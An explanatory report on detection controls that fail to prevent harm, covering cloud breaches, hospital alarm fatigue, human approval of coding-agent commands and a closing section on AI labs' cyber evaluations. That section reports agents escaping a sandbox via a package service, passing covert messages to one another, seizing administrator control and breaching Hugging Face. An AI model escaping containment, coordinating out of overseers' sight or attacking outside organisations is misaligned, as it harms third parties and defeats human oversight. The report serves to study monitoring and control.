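Johnson also argued that AWS could have made its service for handing out credentials harder to abuse, as Google had already done with its own. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the firewall's configuration, not Amazon's infrastructure, had caused the breach. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a more secure version of the service, but customers had to change a setting to block the old one.

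### Logs that nobody acted on

Capital One's logs recorded the theft as it happened. They show the WAF's account listing the bank's storage folders on March 22, which it did not normally do, and then copying files. An alarm on that listing could have alerted the bank the same day.

Capital One instead found out 117 days later from a stranger's email. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025) recounts that Thompson had sent messages about the theft to Kat Valentine, a security professional, who reported it to the bank. The email arrived on July 17, at an address that the bank kept for reports of security flaws. Once Capital One knew where to look, it confirmed the breach within two days, partly by matching its logs to a file that Thompson had posted online.

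The OCC also found that Capital One had failed to set up adequate controls against data loss or "effective dispositioning of alerts", meaning a reliable way to decide what to do about each one. It doesn't specify whether any alert concerned Thompson. If one did, the bank's detective control worked but it failed to respond properly. If none did, the bank was collecting evidence without a control that could recognise it. Neto and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they found that Capital One's controls were insufficient to detect the commands and raise an alarm.

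Encryption was also in place but did not stop the theft. Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but reported that the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data". Such encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but not from someone using an account with permission to decrypt it. The bank had also replaced some sensitive values, such as Social Security numbers, with meaningless stand-ins called tokens. Martini counted only about 120,000 Social Security numbers in the stolen data, compared with tens of millions of applications, so the tokens probably protected most applicants' numbers.

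Capital One's written standards also covered the weakness. Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank had applied a NIST requirement to manage accounts and credentials, but not the related principle that each account should have only the access it needs. An auditor who checked only the requirement to manage accounts and credentials could have passed the bank.

They also list dozens of NIST controls as having "failed". That list is weaker evidence, because they made it by asking which controls could have interrupted each step of the attack, without inspecting the bank's systems. This method would produce a long list for almost any breach. Madnick was also the customers' paid expert on the root causes of the breach, so he knew the case unusually well but was not a neutral party.

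According to the OCC, Capital One's internal audit missed numerous weaknesses in the bank's cloud systems, and the board failed to hold managers accountable for some of those the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax, a credit bureau, keeps financial records on most American adults. In 2017 attackers broke into the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports and stole data on about 148 million people. CIO Dive attributes the breach to an unpatched bug in a web application, but the bug doesn't explain why Equifax took two and a half months to notice the attackers.

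Equifax had a device that decrypted the website's traffic and inspected it for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a file used to verify a system's identity that expires on a set date. When the certificate expired, the device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic but kept letting it through.

Official accounts agree that the device was inactive throughout the theft but disagree about when the certificate expired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, wrote in *Data Protection* (2018) that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The majority staff of the House oversight committee wrote in *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) that the device had been inactive for 19 months. The GAO counted back from the start of the breach in May 2017, and the committee's staff apparently counted back from its discovery in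 July, but this explains less than three months of the difference. The GAO's figure puts the expiry in the middle of 2016, while the committee's puts it around the beginning of that year.

On July 29, 2017, Equifax staff installed a new certificate and saw suspicious traffic almost at once. They took the website offline the next day. By then the attackers had been active for 76 days and had run about 9,000 database queries.

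A working device might not have kept the attackers out, because it was mainly meant to detect them. But it exposed them as soon as it could read the traffic again, so it could plausibly have exposed them in May. How much data that would have protected depends on how quickly staff would have responded. On July 29, they responded within a day.

Equifax could have configured the website to stop working whenever the device couldn't inspect its traffic. Customers would have complained on the day the certificate expired, and somebody would probably have renewed it within hours. Many organisations understandably avoid that arrangement because it turns a missed renewal into an outage. If they let uninspected traffic through instead, they need a separate alarm for when inspection stops. Expired certificates were common at Equifax. The committee's staff found at least 324, including 79 on devices that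 monitored important parts of the business.

### Snowflake's optional second step

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, attackers used stolen usernames and passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and take their data. In *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024), Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the passwords to malware on computers belonging to customers' staff and contractors. It found no sign that the passwords came from a breach of Snowflake itself. Some had been stolen as early as 2020 and still worked because nobody had changed them.

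Snowflake supported multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But users had to enrol themselves, and the accounts that the attackers entered did not have MFA turned on. It would have stopped someone who had only the password. Customers could also have limited logins to their own network addresses, but the affected customers had not.

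Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 potentially exposed organisations. Some of these may have lost nothing, although news reports often give 165 as the number of victims. Outsiders discovered the thefts, as at Capital One. In April 2024 Mandiant learned of stolen database records and traced them to one customer's Snowflake account. It discovered the wider campaign in May and alerted Snowflake.

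An attacker needed only one user who hadn't enrolled in the protection Snowflake offered, and few companies get everyone to opt in, even if Snowflake could reasonably say that its customers chose not to use it.

Snowflake has since changed the rules in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators get a policy that requires MFA for everyone in an account |
| October 2024 | New accounts require MFA by default for people who log in with a password |
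| December 2024 | Snowflake announces that it will block password-only logins for all customers by November 2025 |
| Later | It extends that timetable into 2026 |

Like Amazon's new default for storage buckets, Snowflake's October 2024 change did not apply to existing accounts. Those customers had the most data to lose, but they also had the most programs and habits that depended on the old login, which is probably why Snowflake took much longer to change the rule for them.

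### What counts as a misconfiguration

It is easy to find claims that misconfiguration causes most cloud breaches, but the main sources of data count different things.

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses 12,195 confirmed breaches. It treats misconfiguration as a type of error, typically a mistake by an organisation's own staff that leaves data exposed. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password, Verizon counts that as abuse of credentials, even if the account should have had MFA. In its best-known figures, 22% of breaches began with abuse of credentials, 20% with an exploited vulnerability and 16% with phishing. Those percentages exclude breaches caused by errors, so they can't be used to test a claim about misconfiguration.

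US government guidance uses the term "misconfiguration" much more broadly. *Binding Operational Directive 25-01*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ordered federal agencies to apply a list of required settings to certain cloud services by June 2025. Under a rule like this, an agency is out of compliance whenever a setting differs from the list, even if no one has attacked it. *Top Ten Cybersecurity Misconfigurations* (2023), which CISA published with the National Security Agency, includes unchanged defaults, late software updates, weak MFA and insufficient network monitoring, and most breaches involve at least one of these.

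Security companies that scan their customers' cloud accounts count weaknesses rather than breaches. In its *Cloud Security Risk Report 2025*, Tenable found that 29% of organisations had at least one system that was open to the internet, had a critical vulnerability and had extensive permissions. Capital One's system was similar, but its weak point was a setting rather than the kind of software vulnerability Tenable counts. The sample is also limited to Tenable's customers, who may be more careful than average or may have bought the product because they had problems.

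The three breaches show how much the definition matters:

| Meaning of "misconfiguration" | Capital One | Equifax | Snowflake customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting left data open to anyone, without an attack | No | No | No |
| Someone set up a control wrongly or let it lapse | Yes | Yes, but this hid the theft and did not let the attackers in | Doubtful, since users kept the default |
| Any weakness on the CISA and NSA list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

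The share of breaches that count as misconfigurations is zero under the narrowest meaning of the term and 100% under the broadest. The broad meaning is useful for writing a checklist, because every item on it is worth fixing. But it explains almost nothing about why breaches happen, because it groups a forgotten software update with a firewall account that has excessive permissions. Those problems need different fixes, usually from different teams.

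Scans that look for one specific fault are easier to interpret. SecureWorld describes a search for web servers that outsiders could reach without going through the company's web application firewall (WAF). The researchers mapped the internet domains of 670 companies in the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, and found the fault with high confidence at 135 of them, or 20%. At those companies, an attacker could bypass the WAF even if it was in enforcing mode.

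Even this figure should be interpreted carefully, because a company counts as affected if it has one faulty domain, and large companies have more domains. The 100 largest companies on the list made up 35% of those affected, as one would expect even if they managed each domain as carefully as everyone else.

### The breaches that did not happen

Even if 80% of breached companies had a control that wasn't enforcing, that figure alone wouldn't show that switching it on would have prevented most of the breaches. We would also need to know how common the same weakness is among companies that had no breach.

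Take 1,000 companies, of which 20 suffer a breach in a year, 16 of them with an unenforced control:

| Companies with an unenforced control | Breach rate with an unenforced control | Breach rate with an enforced one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the first row, companies that don't enforce the control are six times as likely to suffer a breach as those that do, while in the second row both groups are equally likely to suffer one. An investigator who studied only the 20 breaches would see the same 80% in both cases. Even the sixfold difference would not prove that enforcement prevented breaches, since companies that enforce their controls probably also update their software faster.

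The Thompson case is unusual because it includes organisations that lost credentials but no data. Thompson searched millions of internet addresses and obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, and Forrest and Sung report that she stole data from 30 or more of them. If those minimums are close to the true numbers, about 85% of the organisations lost no data to her, partly because she could copy only what the credentials had permission to read. She did use some victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The 200 are a poor sample of all cloud customers because she found them by looking for weak settings. Another intruder might also have tried harder to steal their data.

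No figure is available for how many Snowflake customers had accounts without MFA. The company had nearly 10,000 customers at the time, so the 165 notified organisations were less than 2% of them. If half of all customers had at least one unprotected account, about 3% of those exposed were notified. The attackers needed a stolen password as well as an account without MFA, and most exposed customers may just have been lucky that nobody had one of their passwords.

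Breach records also omit thefts that nobody noticed. Equifax found its attackers because it repaired the device meant to detect them, and Capital One learned of its breach because Thompson talked about it. A company whose detection device stayed broken and whose thief kept quiet would be recorded as having had no breach. The records therefore make unenforced detective controls look safer than they are, because the fault that lets a theft continue also keeps it out of the data.

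## Alarms that people stop answering

Capital One's logs recorded a theft that the bank did not notice for 117 days. A control that only detects harm protects people only if someone responds in time, and hospitals have measured such responses more closely than security teams. In one month, monitors in five intensive care units produced about 2.6 million alarms, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms that researchers checked were false. Nurses answer many alarms slowly, but most of the evidence suggests that they are judging which ones matter rather than becoming desensitized. People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of requests, and in a 2026 experiment they caught about one in seven dangerous commands.

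### How many hospital alarms are false

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

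Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm against the full heart tracing and any other available signals. They judged 88.8% of them false. When two reviewers rated the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time.

A single patient with an unusually weak heart signal accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, which makes the average less representative than it looks. But even if every one of that patient's alarms was false, about 80% of everyone else's were false too. The rate also depended heavily on the type of alarm:

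| Alarm | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

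A correct alarm may still need no response. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia after excluding one patient whose implanted device was already treating it. Only 12 of those episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Researchers therefore often count "non-actionable" alarms, which include both false alarms and correct ones that need no response.

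Default settings caused some of the noise. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit. These alarms and repeated alarms for a rhythm problem the staff already knew about averaged 211 an hour for six days.

### Deaths linked to alarms

Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite two counts of alarm-related harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, of which 80 ended in death, or a little over 20 deaths a year. The Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010, or roughly 100 a year. Both counts depend on people reporting events, so the true number could be higher than either.

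Neither figure is a count of alarms that staff heard and ignored. In an analysis that Shah and Senapati cite, errors such as dead batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication accounted for about 47% of reported monitoring incidents. Some of these errors can keep an alarm from sounding, and more attentive nurses wouldn't solve that problem. Still, in 2013 the Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the events it had recorded. In one widely reported death in 2010, a monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

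### What happens after a noisy two hours

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) investigated whether alarm fatigue exists outside the laboratory. They put cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, over 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms about the children's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

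The team looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. It then compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times from a statistical model:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
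|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The bottom row is the least reliable, since it comes from only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and its difference from the middle row could be due to chance. On the ward, the median response was no slower after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after a quiet period (9.8 minutes). The increase came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took almost an hour or longer, compared with 18 minutes or longer after a quiet period.

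The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was. A nurse with a demanding second patient may respond slowly to the first for reasons unrelated to earlier alarms.

The same group therefore ran a larger study on one ward, filming 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours and capturing 11,745 alarms (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017, *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*). Just 50 of these were actionable, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). This time the analysis accounted for many other factors, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

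The original result may therefore have come partly from workload or from differences between patients. Even so, nurses in the second study took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond.

### Numbness or judgement

Slow responses to alarms have two common explanations. One is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to an alarm dulls people's reactions until they barely notice it. The other is that staff learn how rarely an alarm matters and give it an appropriately low priority. Laboratory volunteers soon respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false, but this fits both explanations.

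A nurse desensitised by a noisy period should be slow to answer every kind of alarm afterwards, even dangerous ones, while a nurse who is using judgement should still hurry when the alarm or the patient gives a reason to.

The larger Philadelphia study fits the second prediction better. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm for the same patient had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes if not. They took 11.7 minutes when a relative was in the room and 6.3 minutes otherwise, perhaps because they expected the relative to call for help.

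Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found a similar pattern in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. They monitored ten infants for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. The longer an alarm lasted, the more likely a nurse was to come, and nurses responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. In a questionnaire, nurses reported checking their handheld devices and considering the infant's background before deciding whether to go.

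The 26% is less worrying than it sounds because most of these alarms ended quickly. Alarms for low blood oxygen, the most common type, lasted a median of ten seconds, so they were often over before anyone could have reached the room.

Answering every alarm immediately would also take a lot of time. In the larger Philadelphia study, one alarm in 235 was actionable. If each check took two minutes, a nurse who answered every alarm would spend nearly eight hours, most of a shift, away from other patients for each alarm that needed action.

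Some evidence does point towards desensitisation. The staff in the 2010 case didn't recall deciding to ignore the alarms. In Philadelphia, nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. Years of exposure may have desensitised the experienced nurses, or they may have become better at telling which alarms could wait. A two-hour window is too short to show an effect that builds up over years.

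*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. But self-reported fatigue is a poor measure of how quickly nurses respond to alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Most of the measurement methods were questionnaires, and few studies timed responses.

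Judgement probably explains most of the slow responses, but this is only partly reassuring. Responding slowly to ordinary-looking alarms can be sensible on average and still be fatal to a patient whose emergency begins with one.

The remedy also depends on the explanation. If a hospital silenced half of its alarms at random, this should help desensitised staff, because they would hear less noise. It would not help staff who judge alarms by how often they are true, because the same share of the remaining alarms would be false. Removing the false alarms should help both groups.

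### What hospitals have tried

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes the best-known success, a pilot on one heart unit at Boston Medical Center. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and silenced alarms that staff did not need to act on. It moved important alarms to the highest level, which keeps sounding until a nurse deals with it. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The unit recorded no harm from missed alarms, and emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped fell by half.

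The fall in alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the safety result is much less certain. Such emergencies are rare on a single unit, so their number could easily halve by chance over a short pilot.

Hospitals don't agree on which alarms to keep. The Boston hospital raised accelerated ventricular rhythm to the highest alarm level to make sure nurses saw it. After the study by Drew and colleagues, the San Francisco hospital set the same alarm to silent because guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm. The researchers expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1% of the total. A hospital would need many such changes to match the Boston hospital's reduction.

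A smaller reduction in alarms may not change how staff behave. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that cut alarms by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but the nurses' attitudes and practices did not improve. Only 24 nurses completed both surveys, so the pilot could have missed a modest improvement. But if most of the remaining alarms still required no action, the nurses had little reason to treat them differently.

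Training alone has also had limited success. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses who received a manual responded effectively to 46.9% of alarms, up from 38.9%. They still responded ineffectively to more than half, for example by silencing an alarm without looking for the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review from November 2026, describes better results from combining training with alarm settings adjusted for each patient, which reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue.

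Waiting a few seconds before sounding an alarm is a simple way to filter out brief changes, but it also delays the warning in an emergency. Drew and colleagues calculate that a ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, nearly all of which needed no treatment. A 30-second delay would have removed even more, but the 12 episodes that lasted that long were all cardiac arrests, and in each one the alarm would have reached staff half a minute later.

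More than a decade after the Boston pilot, the evidence is still thin. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, an August 2026 review of nursing measures, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* that some measures may reduce alarms or noise, but that it remains uncertain how they affect safety and how long their effects last. In one German programme, noise fell modestly, and part of the reduction had disappeared by the later follow-up. Alarm settings can drift like any others, so a hospital that cuts its alarms may have to do it again.

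### Target's unanswered alerts

Security teams face the same problem with less information about each alarm. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, an American retailer. Target had recently installed a system from the security company FireEye to detect malicious software.

*Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014) reports that Target's security system raised an alert on November 30, before any card data had left the company. Target's monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alert on to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act. More alerts followed on December 2. Target did not confirm the breach and remove the malware until mid-December, after the US Department of Justice contacted it.

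The FireEye system could also delete malicious software automatically. Two people who had reviewed its performance told the reporters that Target's security team had turned this function off. If so, the system detected the attack in time, but its settings left the decision whether to delete the malware to people who were also handling many other alerts. This was not unusual, because security teams often want a person to make that decision, especially with a new system.

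Target later said that its team had looked at the activity and judged that it did not need immediate follow-up. This sounds more like a mistaken judgement than numbness. The alert gave the malicious software only a generic name, which did little to distinguish the alert from the others. Nurses in the first Philadelphia study had a similar difficulty, because their text messages about alarms contained only the room number and the word "monitor", with nothing about what was wrong.

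Security analysts also receive many alarms that are correct but need no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security monitoring and interviewed 21, and found that many so-called false positives were accurate detections of something legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised program. More accurate detection wouldn't remove these alarms, because the activity was already identified correctly. The detector would also need information about what the organisation permits. The 99% in the title is based on analysts' impressions, not measurement.

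### What 1,095 alarms a day cost

The website in the earlier example received about 1,095 alarms a day, of which 95 were real attacks. If analysts spend five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 91 hours of work a day. Doing this seven days a week would require 16 people working 40-hour weeks, and they would spend just under an hour for each attack they found.

Few companies would pay for that. Teams in Ponemon's survey spent an average of 45 hours a week on WAF alerts. At five minutes each, that is enough for 540 alarms, or 7% of the website's weekly total. What the team gets for those 45 hours depends on which alarms it opens:

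| How the team chooses alarms | Attacks found per day, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| At random | about 7 |
| Only alarms from the most precise rules | about 58 |

The precise rules in the example produce 80 alarms a day, 60 of them correct, so the team can review almost every alarm. It would find about eight times as many attacks while ignoring 93% of its alarms. An auditor who measured only the share of alarms answered would give both teams the same score.

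An analyst may open an alarm hours after the web application firewall let the request through. Blocking requests that match the precise rules would avoid that delay and free analysts for cases that the software can't decide.

### When an AI agent asks for permission

A coding agent that asks before running a command raises a different kind of alarm. The user can't answer too late, because the agent waits, but they can approve the command without reading it.

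Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for larger pieces of work. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

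The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The comparison with plans doesn't help much either, because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer another design.

Many users also set the tool to skip permission prompts. About half the users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

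Experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

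### An experiment with a dangerous command

To see how well people review prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved, but missed six that they had rejected. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the share only to 89.6%.

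Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like alarm fatigue, but it could also be reasonable learning, since dozens of harmless prompts are some evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Many may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about a test environment that contained nothing of theirs. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might do better. In the earlier trials of coding agents, automatic approval greatly increased successful attacks, but the reviewer was a second AI model. Those trials may therefore overstate how much protection a prompt gives when a person answers it.

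Anthropic was using these results to support a change to its own product, and the experiment measured only how often harmful commands got through. A classifier that blocked every command would be useless but would score 100% on this test. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that the classifier doesn't interrupt constantly.

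Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, but it still missed 7% of the attacks. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figure doesn't apply to normal use.

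### How far the hospital comparison goes

Nurses and users of coding agents both answer frequent alarms that rarely matter while trying to do other work. Both groups seem to respond based on what they have learned about the alarms, so urging them to pay more attention is unlikely to help much.

The hospital comparison is less useful for deciding what to do about ignored alarms. A hospital monitor can't treat a patient, so every alarm that matters still needs a person. Monitors could sort their alarms better, since in 91% of false asystole alarms a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the signals the monitor was already receiving. But better sorting would only give nurses fewer alarms to answer, whereas a classifier in enforcing mode can block an agent's dangerous commands itself and so handle most alarms without a person.

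Response time matters more with agents, at least when they don't wait for approval. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to reach a child after an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 14 actions in that time, and about 125 in the 10.4 minutes nurses took to answer other alarms. A person who only receives alerts from such an agent will usually be fixing problems after they happen.

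A prompt avoids this delay by making the agent wait, but that gives the user a reason to approve quickly so the agent can continue. A nurse who ignores an alarm may also get a second chance, because the alarm can keep sounding, and someone is more likely to respond the longer it does. A user who approves a command by mistake usually gets no such reminder, and the command may have deleted a file before they notice.

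Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier reviews each action, and when it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users should see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones should matter more, as with the alarms in Boston. It is uncertain whether people would read those prompts carefully, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts.

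## AI laboratories that ran models with safeguards off

AI companies switch controls off to measure what a model can do without them. In 2026, models in such tests attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after OpenAI staff received an alert about agents' behaviour. Anthropic's models got into outside systems in four incidents, none of which the company noticed at the time. A laboratory has good reason to remove filters that would block a test, but it can still monitor the model during the test.

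### Why laboratories remove the classifiers

Before releasing a model, OpenAI and Anthropic test how well it can find and exploit security flaws, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. Their released products have classifiers that block much of this work. If the classifiers were on during a test, a low score could mean either that the model was weak or that the classifiers had blocked it.

If one model could solve 60% of the tasks in a test and a second model could solve 20%, classifiers that blocked 95% of each model's solutions would reduce the scores to 3% and 1%. The company would learn from these scores that both products were hard to misuse on the day of the test, but not how much more damage the first model could do if somebody stole it or got past the classifiers.

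In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that it leaves the classifiers out to estimate the most a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that such a test is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment usually means a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no internet access. When the classifiers are off, the sandbox is the main control that can prevent harm. If an agent gets out, any harm it causes continues until a monitor detects it and someone responds.

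Cybersecurity tests put unusual strain on a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

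### From the first alert to the breach

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

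The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and eventually found ways through it to the internet. OpenAI gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and at around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
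| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert follows the failure of the package service; staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
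| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials and connect their investigations |

The monitoring tool worked on June 27. It covered the right network, detected suspicious activity and alerted people, who investigated and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move around the network.

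OpenAI does not explain why it let the run continue. One plausible reason is that agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym. A scan is a warning sign on an ordinary network, but most scans during a hacking test may be part of the exercise. If the same alarm goes off for both expected and suspicious scans, staff have little reason to stop a test when they see it.

The responders' findings from June also did not reach everyone who needed them. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Staff closed the route that agents had used to take over the package service, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8, at most about a day after the restart.

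Stopping the run on June 27 might only have delayed the breach. The prototype had picked up some of these behaviors in training, and the agents used a different flaw to get out in July. But a longer pause would have given OpenAI time to find out what the agents were doing with the message board. The company now acknowledges that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

None of the three alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. The one on July 19 concerned actions against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the breach. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intruders by itself, even though commercial models refused to read its logs. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, so it might have identified the source without that third alert.

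### Whether the missing controls would have stopped it

OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitor, which reads what models write before they act, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had already used such monitors, but mainly on its staff's coding agents and not on research runs.

The finding is plausible because the models wrote openly about their attempts to cheat. However, OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. It also gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the monitor would distinguish this run from other ExploitGym runs or page staff about all of them.

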